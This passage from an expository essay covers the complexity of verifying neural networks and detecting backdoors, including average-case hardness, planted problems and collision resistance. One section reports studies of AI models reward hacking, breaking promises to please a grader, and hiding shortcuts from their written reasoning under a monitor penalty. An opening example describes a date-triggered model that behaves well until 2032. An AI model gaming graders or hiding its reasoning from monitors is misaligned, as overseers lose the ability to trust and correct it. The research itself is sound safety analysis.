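They also assume that the model's users send the same kinds of input as its testers. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives this as the main reason to care about tiny probabilities, since a failure that almost never occurs in testing can become common when the inputs change. He imagines a model that repeatedly checks whether it is 2032 yet. It behaves exactly as its developers want until the check succeeds, then does something completely different. Testers could change the dates on the news articles they show it, but an intelligent model might detect other details that don't fit. Such a model could pass every test in 2031 and fail on most queries a year later.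 More tests of the same kind would not help, so Hilton hopes to estimate these probabilities from the model's internals.

### Inputs found by search

Attackers change inputs on purpose, and trained networks have often failed against them. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human. In 2022 researchers trained a second program to exploit KataGo's weaknesses, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The second program won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. The researchers chose Go because they expected Go programs, which are built to beat an opponent, to be unusually hard to exploit.

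In the 2026 verification competition, the best tool found violations in about a third of the problems, mostly on networks that did not come from 3-SAT formulas. The violations were often minor by the standards of AI safety, such as an image classifier changing its answer after a tiny change to the image. But they show how often networks that do well on ordinary inputs fail on inputs that a program has searched for.

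These attacks are good evidence that a guarantee should cover the worst input. They are much weaker evidence that the hardness theorems apply to trained networks, because those theorems concern bad inputs that no efficient algorithm can reliably find, and the failures found here were fairly easy to discover. The networks may also have failures that no practical search would find, but we can't learn that from successful attacks.

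### When training works against the test

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* observes that the adversary might simply be gradient descent. If one model's judgement supplies the reward for training another, training favours whatever scores well, including behaviour that exploits the judge's mistakes. A tool that developers use only to inspect the finished model doesn't directly create this pressure, but some of it arises if they use the results to decide when to abort a training run or change its settings.

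*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that gains reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. In an invented example, completing the task earns a reward of 1, and breaking the rule raises the chance of completing it from 50% to 90%. The monitor catches 10% of violations, and the penalty for each one caught is 3. A violation then adds 0.4 to the expected task reward and carries an expected penalty of 0.3, so training favours it. Increasing the penalty to 5 would raise the expected penalty to 0.5, and training would no longer favour violations. But if the agent learns to halve its chance of getting caught, the expected penalty falls to 0.25 and training favours violations again. Baum concludes that further training can make such an agent less safe by making it better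 at evading the monitor.

Google reported a related effect in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

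Nobody was trying to make the model hide anything, but it could avoid the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing less about them, and writing less did not reduce its reward. In a comparable run without this penalty on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and Google did not use it for a released model, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

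A model can also learn to optimise for the test itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies whether models follow their developers' wishes or the preferences of the grader, the automated process that scores their work in training. These are hard to tell apart, because a model trying to please the grader behaves correctly whenever the grader rewards correct behaviour. To separate them, the researchers further trained two copies of a model on invented articles and memos. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other the reverse.

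They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing a coding task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

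The same pattern appeared with harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions favored the grader's preferences more strongly over those of users or OpenAI's leadership, though the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The results changed much less when users' preferences conflicted with the leadership's, so the models had not simply become more responsive to the invented documents. Højmark and colleagues point out that more varied training tasks may not remove the problem, because a model that correctly predicts the grader's preferences still earns full reward.

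Training pushes some models further in this direction than others. The security company Gray Swan tested how often 20 models took shortcuts to a high score instead of doing the task as intended. *Google Gemini 3.8 Flash triche dans les tâches quotidiennes* (Developpez.com, 2026) reports rates from 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash down to 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. This range suggests that developers can greatly reduce the shortcuts that tests detect.

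The concealment in these studies is also much weaker than cryptographic concealment, which would defeat every efficient test, even with access to all the weights. Google could count the silent shortcuts because they were visible in the solutions. Højmark and colleagues exposed the late o3 version's priorities by training it on invented documents. They also cite work by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor that reads the model's internal activity found signs of unstated reasoning about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. Studies like these can only report concealment that somebody detected, so they cannot rule out a stronger kind, but they contain no example of gradient descent hiding something from every efficient test.

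## Average-case complexity, and what it would mean for trained networks

Critics of the hardness theorems expect that training rarely or never produces hard networks. To make "rarely" precise, we need a probability distribution over networks. Average-case complexity studies problems together with such distributions, and it includes cases where worst-case hardness implies hardness for most instances.

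### Efficient on average

A distributional problem is a problem paired with a probability distribution over its inputs for each input size n. Verifying networks whose weights are independent draws from a normal distribution is one distributional problem. Verifying the networks that a particular training program produces is another, and it may be much easier or much harder.

Bogdanov and Trevisan explain that polynomial average running time doesn't work as a definition of efficiency on average, because changing the machine can make the average exponential. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every n-bit input except one, which takes 2ⁿ steps. With n = 50 and all inputs equally likely, the average is about 2,501 steps. On a machine that needs the square of the original number of steps, a normal input takes 6.25 million steps, but the average rises to about 10¹⁵ because of one input in 2⁵⁰.

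Leonid Levin's definition from 1986 allows an algorithm to be very slow on some inputs, provided that slower inputs are correspondingly rarer. An algorithm is efficient on average if there are a polynomial p and a constant ε > 0 such that, for every T,

Pr[running time ≥ T] ≤ p(n) / T^ε

With p(n) = n² and ε = 1, at most one input in a thousand takes 1,000n² steps or more. Squaring the running time only halves ε, so changing the machine doesn't affect whether an algorithm meets the definition.

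In practice we would stop a slow algorithm after some time limit and record "don't know", which leads to an equivalent definition. An errorless algorithm is never wrong, but it may return "don't know" on a fraction δ of inputs. We choose δ, and the algorithm must run in time polynomial in n/δ. A weaker definition lets the algorithm give wrong answers on a fraction δ of inputs, without indicating which.

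Random 3-SAT shows how much it matters whether an algorithm may sometimes be wrong. Experiments suggest that nearly all random formulas are satisfiable below about 4.26 clauses per variable, and nearly none above. With 10,000 variables and 100,000 clauses, a program can answer "unsatisfiable" without reading the formula and almost always be right. An errorless algorithm can give that answer only if it has ruled out every assignment. The best efficient method in Bogdanov and Trevisan's 2008 survey does this for most formulas only when the number of clauses grows faster than n^1.5, where n is the number of variables. For 10,000 variables, n^1.5 is a million.

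Similarly, if one network in a thousand has a backdoor, a detector that clears every network is right 99.9% of the time without finding any backdoors. For safety, we usually want an errorless algorithm. The verifiers in the annual competition aim to be errorless, and their timeouts are the "don't know" answers.

### Five possible worlds

NP-hard problems might all be easy on average. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, each consistent with what theorists could prove:

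| World | What is true there |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, so every NP problem is easy even in the worst case |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average under every samplable distribution |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not |
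| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists |

A samplable distribution is one that an efficient randomised program can draw from. *Quantum Pessiland* (2026) notes that Pessiland has hard problems but essentially no classical cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that we live in Cryptomania, but *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) confirms that nobody has proved which world we live in.

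Ruling out Heuristica would mean proving that if NP problems are hard in the worst case, some are also hard on average. The best result so far is Shuichi Hirahara's from 2021. It concerns the polynomial hierarchy, which extends NP with questions that alternate between "there is" and "for all", such as whether a network has a small circuit that matches it on every input. As *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the theorem, if every problem in the hierarchy is easy on average, then each has an algorithm that solves every instance in time 2^O(n/log n). That is faster than exponential but still far from polynomial.

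They also describe an older theorem by Dan Gutfreund, Ronen Shaltiel and Amnon Ta-Shma that bears more directly on verification. Suppose no efficient randomised algorithm solves every NP problem. Then any efficient algorithm that attempts 3-SAT often errs on some samplable distribution of formulas. We can translate those formulas into networks, so every efficient verifier has its own samplable distribution of networks on which it often errs. This is compatible with Heuristica, because a different algorithm may handle each distribution. But it means that someone who knows which verifier an auditor uses can, in principle, produce networks on which that verifier often errs.

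### From the worst case to the average

For some problems, we can prove that random instances are as hard as the worst ones. The proof is a worst-case to average-case reduction, which turns an algorithm that works on most inputs into one that works on every input. Richard Lipton found a particularly simple reduction for the permanent of a matrix in 1991.

The permanent of an n-by-n matrix is the sum of all products formed by taking one entry from each row, with no two in the same column. For a two-by-two matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the permanent is ad + bc. It is the determinant without the minus signs, but nobody knows an efficient way to compute it, and computing it is at least as hard as solving any NP problem. We do all arithmetic modulo a prime larger than n + 1, so there are finitely many matrices and we can make them equally likely.

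Suppose somebody has a fast program that computes the permanent correctly for most matrices. We want the permanent of one particular matrix M, which may be among those the program gets wrong. We choose a random matrix X and ask the program for the permanents of

M + X, M + 2X, …, M + (n + 1)X

Each of these matrices, taken alone, is uniformly random, so the program is as likely to be right about it as about any random matrix. The permanent of M + kX is a sum of products of n entries, each linear in k, so it is a polynomial in k of degree at most n. The n + 1 values determine this polynomial, and its value at k = 0 is the permanent of M.

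Here is an example modulo 11. M has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and its permanent is 4 + 6 = 10. The random matrix X has rows (5, 1) and (2, 7).

| k | Rows of M + kX (mod 11) | Permanent (mod 11) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 3), (5, 0) | 4 |
| 2 | (0, 4), (7, 7) | 6 |
| 3 | (5, 5), (9, 3) | 5 |

For a polynomial q of degree 2, q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). So we get q(0) = 12 − 18 + 5 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11, without running the program on M itself.

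The method works only if the program is right at every point. If the program is wrong on a fraction ε of matrices, the chance of at least one wrong value is at most (n + 1)ε. For n = 10 there are 11 points, so an error rate of 1/33, or about 3%, gives at least a two-thirds chance that all the values are right. We can then repeat the procedure with new choices of X and take the most common answer. After 101 repetitions, the chance that most of them are wrong is at most about 3 in 10,000.

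So a program that correctly computes 97% of ten-by-ten permanents gives us a method for computing all of them. This simple version tolerates fewer errors as n grows, only about 0.3% at n = 100, but later versions can correct wrong values. *Sampling and the complexity of nature* (2020) describes one that works if the program is right on slightly more than three quarters of matrices. According to *The Average-Case Complexity of Counting Cliques in Erdos-Renyi Hypergraphs* (2019), the permanent is hard to compute on random inputs, even with only a polynomially small chance of success, unless an efficient randomised algorithm can compute it for every matrix.

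Network verification has no obvious counterpart. Adding random numbers to a trained network's weights doesn't produce another typical trained network, so an algorithm that works on trained networks may fail on the altered ones. Even if we knew whether each altered network was safe, no low-degree polynomial relates those answers to the one we want.

### Lattices, and a barrier for NP-complete problems

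Several problems in cryptography do have such reductions, including the discrete logarithm and RSA problems (*Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics*, 2022). Other examples involve lattices, the regular grids in many dimensions that appear in the shortest vector problem. In 1996 Miklós Ajtai constructed a function and proved that anyone who could invert it on random inputs could estimate the length of the shortest vector in every lattice, to within a polynomial factor. Oded Regev and others later built public-key encryption with similar guarantees. If these lattice problems are hard in the worst case (the subject of some of the 2026 results), randomly chosen keys are secure.

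A similar reduction from 3-SAT would rule out Heuristica. Lipton's reduction is non-adaptive, meaning that it fixes all its questions before receiving any answers, and Bogdanov and Trevisan showed that a reduction of this kind from 3-SAT is very unlikely to exist. They proved that if an NP-complete problem had a non-adaptive reduction to the average case of some NP problem, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third level. Further alternations of "there is" and "for all" would then add no power, which most theorists think is false.

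The idea goes back to Joan Feigenbaum and Lance Fortnow. Suppose a reduction could turn any formula into random questions about some NP problem. Somebody could then convince us that a formula is unsatisfiable by answering the questions and giving a solution for every "yes", so that we could check it. They could still lie by answering "no" when the correct answer is "yes", but if we knew what share of random questions should get a "yes", we would notice when too many were missing. Unsatisfiability would then have short proofs that are easy to check, given a little extra information for each input size, and theorists doubt that such proofs exist.

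The lattice reductions avoid this barrier because the problems they start from have short proofs for both "yes" and "no" answers, and so are probably not NP-complete. The barrier also does not rule out reductions that choose later questions based on earlier answers, or that inspect the average-case algorithm's code. For now, though, the NP-hardness of verification does not give us a distribution of networks on which verification is provably hard.

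### Planted problems

When no reduction from the worst case is available, researchers often study planted problems, in which someone hides a structure in otherwise random data. A planted backdoor is loosely similar, except that it would be hidden in a network's weights.

The standard example is the planted clique. Take 10,000 points and join each pair with probability ½. A clique is a set of points that are all joined to one another, and the largest one that arises by chance has about 21 points. Now choose k points at random and join all of them to one another. If k is 40, the planted clique is almost certainly the largest, and an exhaustive search would find it. But the known efficient algorithms work only when k is at least a constant times 100, the square root of the number of points.

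Nobody has proved that smaller cliques are hard to find. *Computational Complexity of Statistical Inference* (Bresler, Hopkins and colleagues) describes two main kinds of evidence that planted problems are hard. First, researchers have shown that efficient algorithms for various statistical problems could be used to find planted cliques, so those problems are hard if finding planted cliques is hard. Second, they have proved that particular families of algorithms fail, including local search and methods that use only averages over the data. These proofs can mislead, because an algorithm outside the family may succeed. In one model of noisy data, an analysis based on local search suggests that recovering the signal is hard, but simple algebraic methods recover it.

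Planted problems also show how fragile an average-case algorithm can be. If the clique is somewhat larger, its members have noticeably more connections than other points, and we can find it by picking the k best-connected points. *Beyond Worst-Case Analysis* describes an adversary who may only remove connections outside the clique. The adversary can make this method fail by removing connections between members and non-members until the members no longer have unusually many, even though these removals make the clique stand out more by leaving fewer competing ones. More sophisticated algorithms still work against this adversary. A backdoor detector that relies on some statistic of the weights could have the same weakness, even if it worked on every backdoored network its developers had tried.

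### Adding noise to the worst case

Smoothed analysis, which explains why the simplex method is fast, falls between worst-case and average-case analysis. When the noise level σ is zero, it is ordinary worst-case analysis, and when σ is very large, the adversary's choice hardly matters. Smoothed analysis also explains why Lloyd's method, a popular algorithm for k-means clustering, finishes quickly in practice even though it takes exponentially many steps on some data sets.

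Verification, however, does not in general become easy when we add a little noise to the weights. We can see this from the network built from a 3-SAT formula with n variables. Its output reaches n if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds n − 1 if it is unsatisfiable, so we can still distinguish the two cases when noise moves the output by less than ½. In the four-variable example, changing every weight by up to 0.003, including those equal to zero, moves the output by less than ½ for all inputs between −1 and 1.

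The permitted noise shrinks only polynomially as the formula grows. If a verifier's expected running time were polynomial in the network's size and in 1/σ, like the simplex method's, we could solve any 3-SAT formula efficiently by building its network, adding the noise ourselves, and running the verifier. So if 3-SAT has no efficient randomised algorithm, no verifier has this guarantee. The argument doesn't rule out such a guarantee for linear programming, because linear programming has an efficient worst-case algorithm.

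Slight noise in the weights therefore can't explain why trained networks would be easy to verify. If they are easy to verify, the reason must be a more specific property of the weights that training produces.

### A training run as a sampler

A training program uses a random seed to generate the starting weights and the order of the data, then takes a planned number of gradient steps and outputs the final weights. With the program and data fixed, the seed determines the result, apart from small numerical differences between runs on parallel hardware, which we can treat as extra randomness. Running the program with a random seed therefore samples a trained network. The program also counts as efficient in the theoretical sense, even if the run takes a lot of compute. So trained networks follow a samplable distribution, and average-case questions about them are well defined. For example, a given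 verifier with a given time limit fails on some fixed fraction of seeds.

(To speak of polynomial time, we also need a rule for training ever larger networks, because every running time is trivially polynomial if there is only one input size.)

In Algorithmica, verification is easy for every network. In Heuristica, it is easy on average for every training program, and the critics are right in a very strong sense. In the other three of the five worlds, some NP problem is hard on average under a samplable distribution, and we can translate its instances into a samplable distribution of networks that are hard to verify. But Bogdanov and Trevisan call distributions obtained this way very unnatural, and we can't infer from their existence whether the networks that training produces are hard to verify.

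We can study that distribution by sampling from it. If we train 1,000 small networks with different seeds and a verifier settles the question for all of them, we can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.3% of seeds. This works for errorless verifiers because they fail only by giving no answer, which we can count. If a verifier can give wrong answers, we need another way to learn the truth before we can measure how often it does. For the largest models, developers can't afford 1,000 runs, so the sample may be a single network.

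A theorem would avoid the need for so many runs, but proving one would require a mathematical description of the distribution. Random networks have a one-line description, which is why researchers have been able to prove hardness results about them. For trained networks we have only the training program. We can run it to draw samples, but nobody knows how to use it to calculate the probability of a given set of weights.

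Complexity theorists make a related distinction between samplable distributions, which we can efficiently draw from, and computable ones, for which we can efficiently calculate the total probability of all strings up to any given one in alphabetical order. Every computable distribution is samplable, but if one-way functions exist, some samplable distributions are not computable. For example, if f is a one-way function, we can easily draw a random x and output f(x) followed by x. If we could compute the probabilities of these outputs, we could start from f(x) and recover x one bit at a time by checking which continuations have positive probability.

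We may not need a complete description of trained weights if we can prove that nearly all trained networks have some property that makes verification easy, such as having few ReLUs whose sign is in doubt. The competition results suggest that some small networks have such a property, but nobody has proved this for the networks that a realistic training program produces.

### Computable distributions over text

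*How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (Fortnow, 2026) gives a general account of trained models in these terms. It concerns the distribution of a model's outputs, not the distribution of its weights over random seeds, so it doesn't supply the missing description. It does help explain what training tends to leave out.

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token given the text so far. We can efficiently find the total probability of all texts up to a given one in alphabetical order by multiplying and adding these probabilities. The model therefore represents a computable distribution, even if its training data came from a distribution that is only samplable. Fortnow treats the weights as extra information supplied to an efficient program, and notes that the usual way of calculating token probabilities never gives a probability of exactly zero.

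Fortnow's main theorem concerns a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random key into a long string that no efficient test can distinguish from random bits. Suppose the key has 128 bits and the output has 1,000. Someone with unlimited computing power could describe each output by its key, using 128 bits. A model that treats all 1,000-bit strings as equally likely needs 1,000 bits. He proves that if a model of the kind he describes does at least as well as this uniform model, it must be almost uniform too, so it can't capture any noticeable part of the 872-bit saving.

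The proof uses the fact that a model assigning probability μ(x) to a string x can encode x in about log₂ 1/μ(x) bits. By assumption, this code length averages at most 1,000 bits on the generator's outputs. It must average almost the same on truly random strings, because otherwise it would give an efficient test for distinguishing them from the generator's outputs. But no code can average fewer than 1,000 bits on truly random strings, and only the uniform model achieves exactly 1,000, so the model must be very close to uniform. In a blog post, *Machine Learning and Complexity* (2026), Fortnow compares this to calling a coin toss random because the physics is too complicated to work out.

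This partly supports the critics, since it suggests that models treat cryptographically hidden patterns in their data as noise. But the theorem is about how well a model predicts on average, which a rare trigger barely affects. Fortnow also gives an example in which the best model contains a secret. Suppose every training example is a message encrypted with the same key, followed by the unencrypted message. A network with the key in its weights could predict every message perfectly. If the encryption is secure, efficient training can't find that network from the examples, but someone who already knows the key could write it into the weights.

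### Choosing among seeds

An average-case guarantee over seeds also applies only if nobody picks the seed. Suppose a verifier fails on one seed in 1,000. Someone who wants a network that defeats it can keep training networks with new seeds until the verifier fails on one. This takes about 1,000 runs on average, and 5,000 runs give a 99% chance of success. The network they deliver was trained with the prescribed program and data and a valid seed, but the verifier fails on it every time.

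If a person can do N training runs and the verifier fails on a fraction ε of seeds, their chance of finding a failure is at most Nε. An average-case guarantee gives no protection against someone with no limit on runs unless the failure rate is zero. Selecting among runs can also raise the failure rate for honest developers. If they train 20 networks and keep the one with the best test scores, its failure rate could be up to 20 times the rate for a random seed, although it will be lower if the scores have little to do with what makes a network hard to verify.

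Levin found an extreme version of the same problem, a distribution under which any computational problem that is easy on average is also easy in the worst case. The distribution gives high probability to inputs with short descriptions. If an algorithm fails on some input of size n, then "the first input of size n on which this algorithm fails" is a short description of one, so that input gets a substantial probability. Someone who discards seeds can do much the same by delivering the first network on which the verifier fails.

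Cryptographers deal with this by requiring a failure rate so small that no feasible number of attempts would find a failure. A rate of 2⁻⁸⁰ would stop anyone who can only choose seeds. But no feasible number of training runs could confirm such a rate, so we would have to prove it, and that would require a usable description of the distribution of networks that training produces. Even then, the proof would not cover a network whose weights someone edited after training, because that network no longer comes from the distribution.

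## Hardness proved for random and honestly trained networks

Two theorems show that hardness does not require contrived weights. Critics conclude that it does because the hardness proofs for verification use weights arranged to encode a logical formula. The first theorem shows that networks with purely random weights can be hard to learn from examples. The second covers networks trained honestly on top of a random first layer. It shows that these networks have pairs of very different inputs with nearly equal outputs, and that no efficient algorithm can find such a pair. Both theorems rest on unproved assumptions, and the networks they cover differ somewhat from a trained language model.

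### Learning a network with random weights

Daniely and Vardi study networks with n inputs and one hidden layer of about log² n ReLUs. (For a thousand inputs, log² n is about 100 if we take logarithms to base 2.) The weights into the hidden layer are independent random draws, for example from a normal distribution or uniformly from an interval. The network adds up the ReLUs and caps the sum at 1:

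h(x) = min(1, σ(w₁·x) + … + σ(wₘ·x))

Here wᵢ·x is the weighted sum that hidden node i takes of the inputs.

The learner must again reach an average squared error of at most 1/10, this time with probability at least 3/4 over the draw of the weights and its own random choices. This standard is modest, since always answering ½ gives an error of at most 1/4, but meeting it requires learning something about the network. Daniely and Vardi prove that no efficient learner meets it for every distribution of inputs if refuting random K-SAT formulas is hard. The learner may use any method and return any kind of predictor, so the theorem isn't limited to gradient descent.

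K-SAT is like 3-SAT but with K variables in each clause, and random formulas with many clauses are again almost always unsatisfiable. To refute such formulas, an algorithm must reliably tell them apart from satisfiable ones. This gets easier as the number of clauses grows, and for K of 4 or more, the best algorithms that Daniely and Vardi cite need about n^(K/2) clauses for n variables. Daniely and Vardi assume that for every fixed power d there is some K for which no efficient algorithm can refute random formulas with n^d clauses. For example, when K is 22, known algorithms can't handle n^10 clauses because they need about n^11. The evidence for this assumption is that several broad families of algorithms provably fail. Daniely and Vardi think it would take a dramatic breakthrough to derive such a hardness result from P ≠ NP alone.

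A learner would help with refutation because we can translate a formula into a list of labelled examples. If the formula is satisfiable, some network of a special kind produces all the labels, while if the formula is random, the labels are coin flips. We train the learner on some of the examples and test it on others. It does well in the first case, but no learner can predict coin flips, so we can tell from its test score which kind of formula we had. The learner may need n^d examples for some large d, which is why the assumption has to cover every power of n.

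So far the network is still a special one, with unknown weights of +1 and −1. The next step makes its weights random without anyone having to know them. Take a single hidden node with secret weights (1, −1, 1) and the input (1, 1, −1), so that the weighted sum is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. We draw three random multipliers, say 0.5, −2 and 0.8, and divide the inputs by them, which gives (2, −0.5, −1.25). A node with weights (0.5, 2, 0.8) computes the same sum from these new inputs:

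0.5 × 2 + 2 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × (−1.25) = −1

The new weights are our multipliers with some signs flipped. If positive and negative multipliers are equally likely, the new weights have the same distribution as fresh random draws, whatever the secret signs were. We use the same multipliers for every example and leave the labels unchanged. For several hidden nodes, Daniely and Vardi use a random matrix instead of separate multipliers.

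After this step the weights are random and the inputs encode the formula. The inputs do not have to be extreme. For a simple convolutional network, in which each hidden node applies the same weights to a different part of the input, the theorem holds with standard random initialisation and inputs whose entries are typically of size 1.

### Typical properties of random weights do not help

Daniely and Vardi show that a property of the weights, such as no two hidden nodes computing nearly the same sum, cannot make learning easy if at least 90% of random networks have it. A learner that succeeded with probability 0.9 on every network with the property would succeed on a random network with probability at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is more than the 3/4 that their theorem rules out.

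So any property of trained weights that makes the networks easy to learn under every input distribution must be one that random weights usually lack. Such a property may exist, since training moves weights away from their random starting point, and Daniely and Vardi suggest looking for one.

The theorem's main limit is that the adversary chooses the input distribution after seeing the weights. Daniely, Srebro and Vardi (2023), in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable*, reverse the order by fixing any distribution over inputs of a given length before drawing the weights. A polynomial-time algorithm then learns these networks on average, for any fixed number of layers and any fixed error, provided the hidden layers are wide enough. This works because a wide random network computes almost the same function as a low-degree polynomial, which is easy to learn. Ordinary stochastic gradient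 descent on a ReLU network can serve as the algorithm.

The paper's general bound on the running time is polynomial, but for one hidden layer of ReLUs and an error of 0.1, it is the size of the network raised to a power in the millions. Gradient descent may be far faster in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

In *Computational Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023), the inputs are harmless, following a normal distribution, but an adversary chooses the weights, which are then changed by a little random noise. Earlier work had given an efficient algorithm for networks with one hidden layer in this setting. With two hidden layers, learning is hard, assuming that some pseudorandom generators remain secure even when each output bit depends on only a fixed number of bits of the key.

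| Weights | Inputs | Hidden layers | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Adversary picks the distribution after seeing the weights | 1 | Hard |
| Random | Distribution fixed before the weights | Any fixed number | Easy, to any fixed accuracy |
| Adversary's choice plus noise | Normal | 1 | Easy |
| Adversary's choice plus noise | Normal | 2 | Hard |

In both hard cases, an adversary chooses either the inputs or the weights. Training matches none of the rows. The data comes before the weights, as in the second row, but in training the weights depend on the data.

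Random networks also become harder to learn as they get deeper. Daniely and Vardi cite work showing that random networks with more than about log n layers are hard to learn for statistical query learners, which use only averages over the data. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) reports experiments in which current training methods learned shallow random networks but did sharply worse as depth increased. Language models have many layers, but their weights are not random, so these results are weak evidence about them.

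### Colliding inputs in honestly trained networks

Unlike an auditor with white-box access, the learner in these theorems doesn't see the weights. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a hardness result that holds even for someone who has all the weights. The paper is mainly about tampering, but part of it applies to networks that nobody has tampered with.

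These networks meet three conditions:

- The first layer multiplies the n inputs by a matrix of independent normal random numbers and produces only m outputs, where m is much smaller than n. Training leaves this matrix frozen.
- The later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances very much. Training may otherwise change them freely.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

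A random first layer is an established technique in machine learning. William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that a random matrix approximately preserves the distances within any modestly sized set of points, so it can reduce the data's dimension without losing much. But the guarantee applies only to points chosen without looking at the matrix, so here too it matters whether the inputs or the weights are chosen first.

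A counting argument shows that some distant inputs must produce nearly the same first-layer outputs. Suppose the input has n = 1,000 coordinates, the first layer has m = 20 outputs, and we change every coordinate by +1 or −1. The new input is √1000, or about 32, away from the old one. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, ways to choose the signs.

For any one choice, each first-layer output changes by a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 32. The probability that it changes by less than 10⁻¹³ is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, and the probability that all 20 outputs change by less than this is about

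(2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻²⁹²

With 10³⁰¹ choices, we should expect about a billion that leave every output unchanged to within 10⁻¹³. In general, the smallest achievable change shrinks roughly like 2^(−n/m). Bogdanov and colleagues prove that when m is much smaller than n, the number of solutions varies little from one random matrix to another, so a few unusual matrices do not distort the average.

The best efficient algorithm the paper cites for choosing the signs does not find one of these choices. It reduces the change in each output only to about √m, or 4.5 in this example, ignoring a constant factor. The best choices make the change more than ten trillion times smaller.

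The evidence that no efficient algorithm can close this gap comes from lattice problems. *Symmetric Perceptrons, Number Partitioning and Lattices* (Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2025) proved that finding such signs for a random matrix is hard if approximating the shortest vector in a lattice is hard in the worst case. *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss* (Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to changes by any whole numbers in a limited range. This neural network problem therefore has a worst-case to average-case reduction, which verification in general lacks.

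Under the lattice assumption, no efficient algorithm can find a nonzero whole-number change to the inputs that moves every output by less than 1/m^ε, for any fixed ε > 0. Changing a single input by 1 already moves each output by about 1, so efficient algorithms can hardly improve on that trivial change. The theorem describes what happens as networks grow, so it doesn't establish how hard the search is at n = 1,000 and m = 20.

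The result extends to the whole network because the later layers are assumed not to shrink distances too much. For example, if they shrink distances by at most a factor of 100, two inputs whose final outputs differ by δ have first-layer outputs that differ by at most 100δ. So an efficient way to find collisions in the full network would also find them in the random matrix, whatever the later layers have learned.

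### Cryptography without a designer

Cryptographers usually build hard problems carefully from rigid algebraic structures, where a small change can destroy the security. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore find it remarkable that a random matrix, a natural building block of machine learning, has the same source of hardness as post-quantum encryption. They conclude that natural networks "inherently possess cryptographic properties" and that useful learning can take place on top of them.

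This is a convincing reply to the claim that someone must plant the hardness. Nobody hides a formula or a key in an honestly trained network of this kind, and nearly all such networks are hard in this sense. But the hardness comes from a matrix that gradient descent never changes, so the theorem leaves open whether training itself can create a hard problem.

Bogdanov and colleagues also tested whether such networks can learn something useful. They trained one on small greyscale pictures of clothing, with a frozen layer that reduced 784 pixels to 256 numbers. A simple classifier using the network's output was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. This accuracy is respectable, but the compression was mild, with n/m at about 3 and 2^(−n/m) at about 1/8, against 2⁻⁵⁰ in the example above. Larger changes to the pixels would widen the gap between what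 exists and what an algorithm can find, but the experiment doesn't show that networks with extreme compression learn well.

The hardness also depends on the activation function, the non-linear function applied to each weighted sum. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies a random layer whose inputs and outputs are all +1 or −1. If the activation is constant above some modest threshold, and there are few enough outputs relative to inputs, an efficient algorithm finds two very different inputs that push every sum above the threshold and so produce identical outputs.

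This causes a problem for ordinary ReLUs, which return 0 for negative sums. If we flip the signs of both inputs, every sum becomes negative, and a ReLU layer without added constants returns all zeros for both. Bogdanov and colleagues avoid this by using leaky ReLUs, which instead multiply negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01.

Benedetti and colleagues do find hardness for activations that switch between +1 and −1 many times, though few practical networks use such activations. They prove that the problem is hard for online algorithms, which read the matrix one column at a time and fix each input before seeing the next column. They conjecture that every efficient algorithm fails when the number of outputs is close enough to the number of inputs. The earlier paper *Are Neural Networks Collision Resistant?* (Benedetti, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2025) gives similar evidence from statistical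 physics and numerical experiments.

### How far this is from a language model

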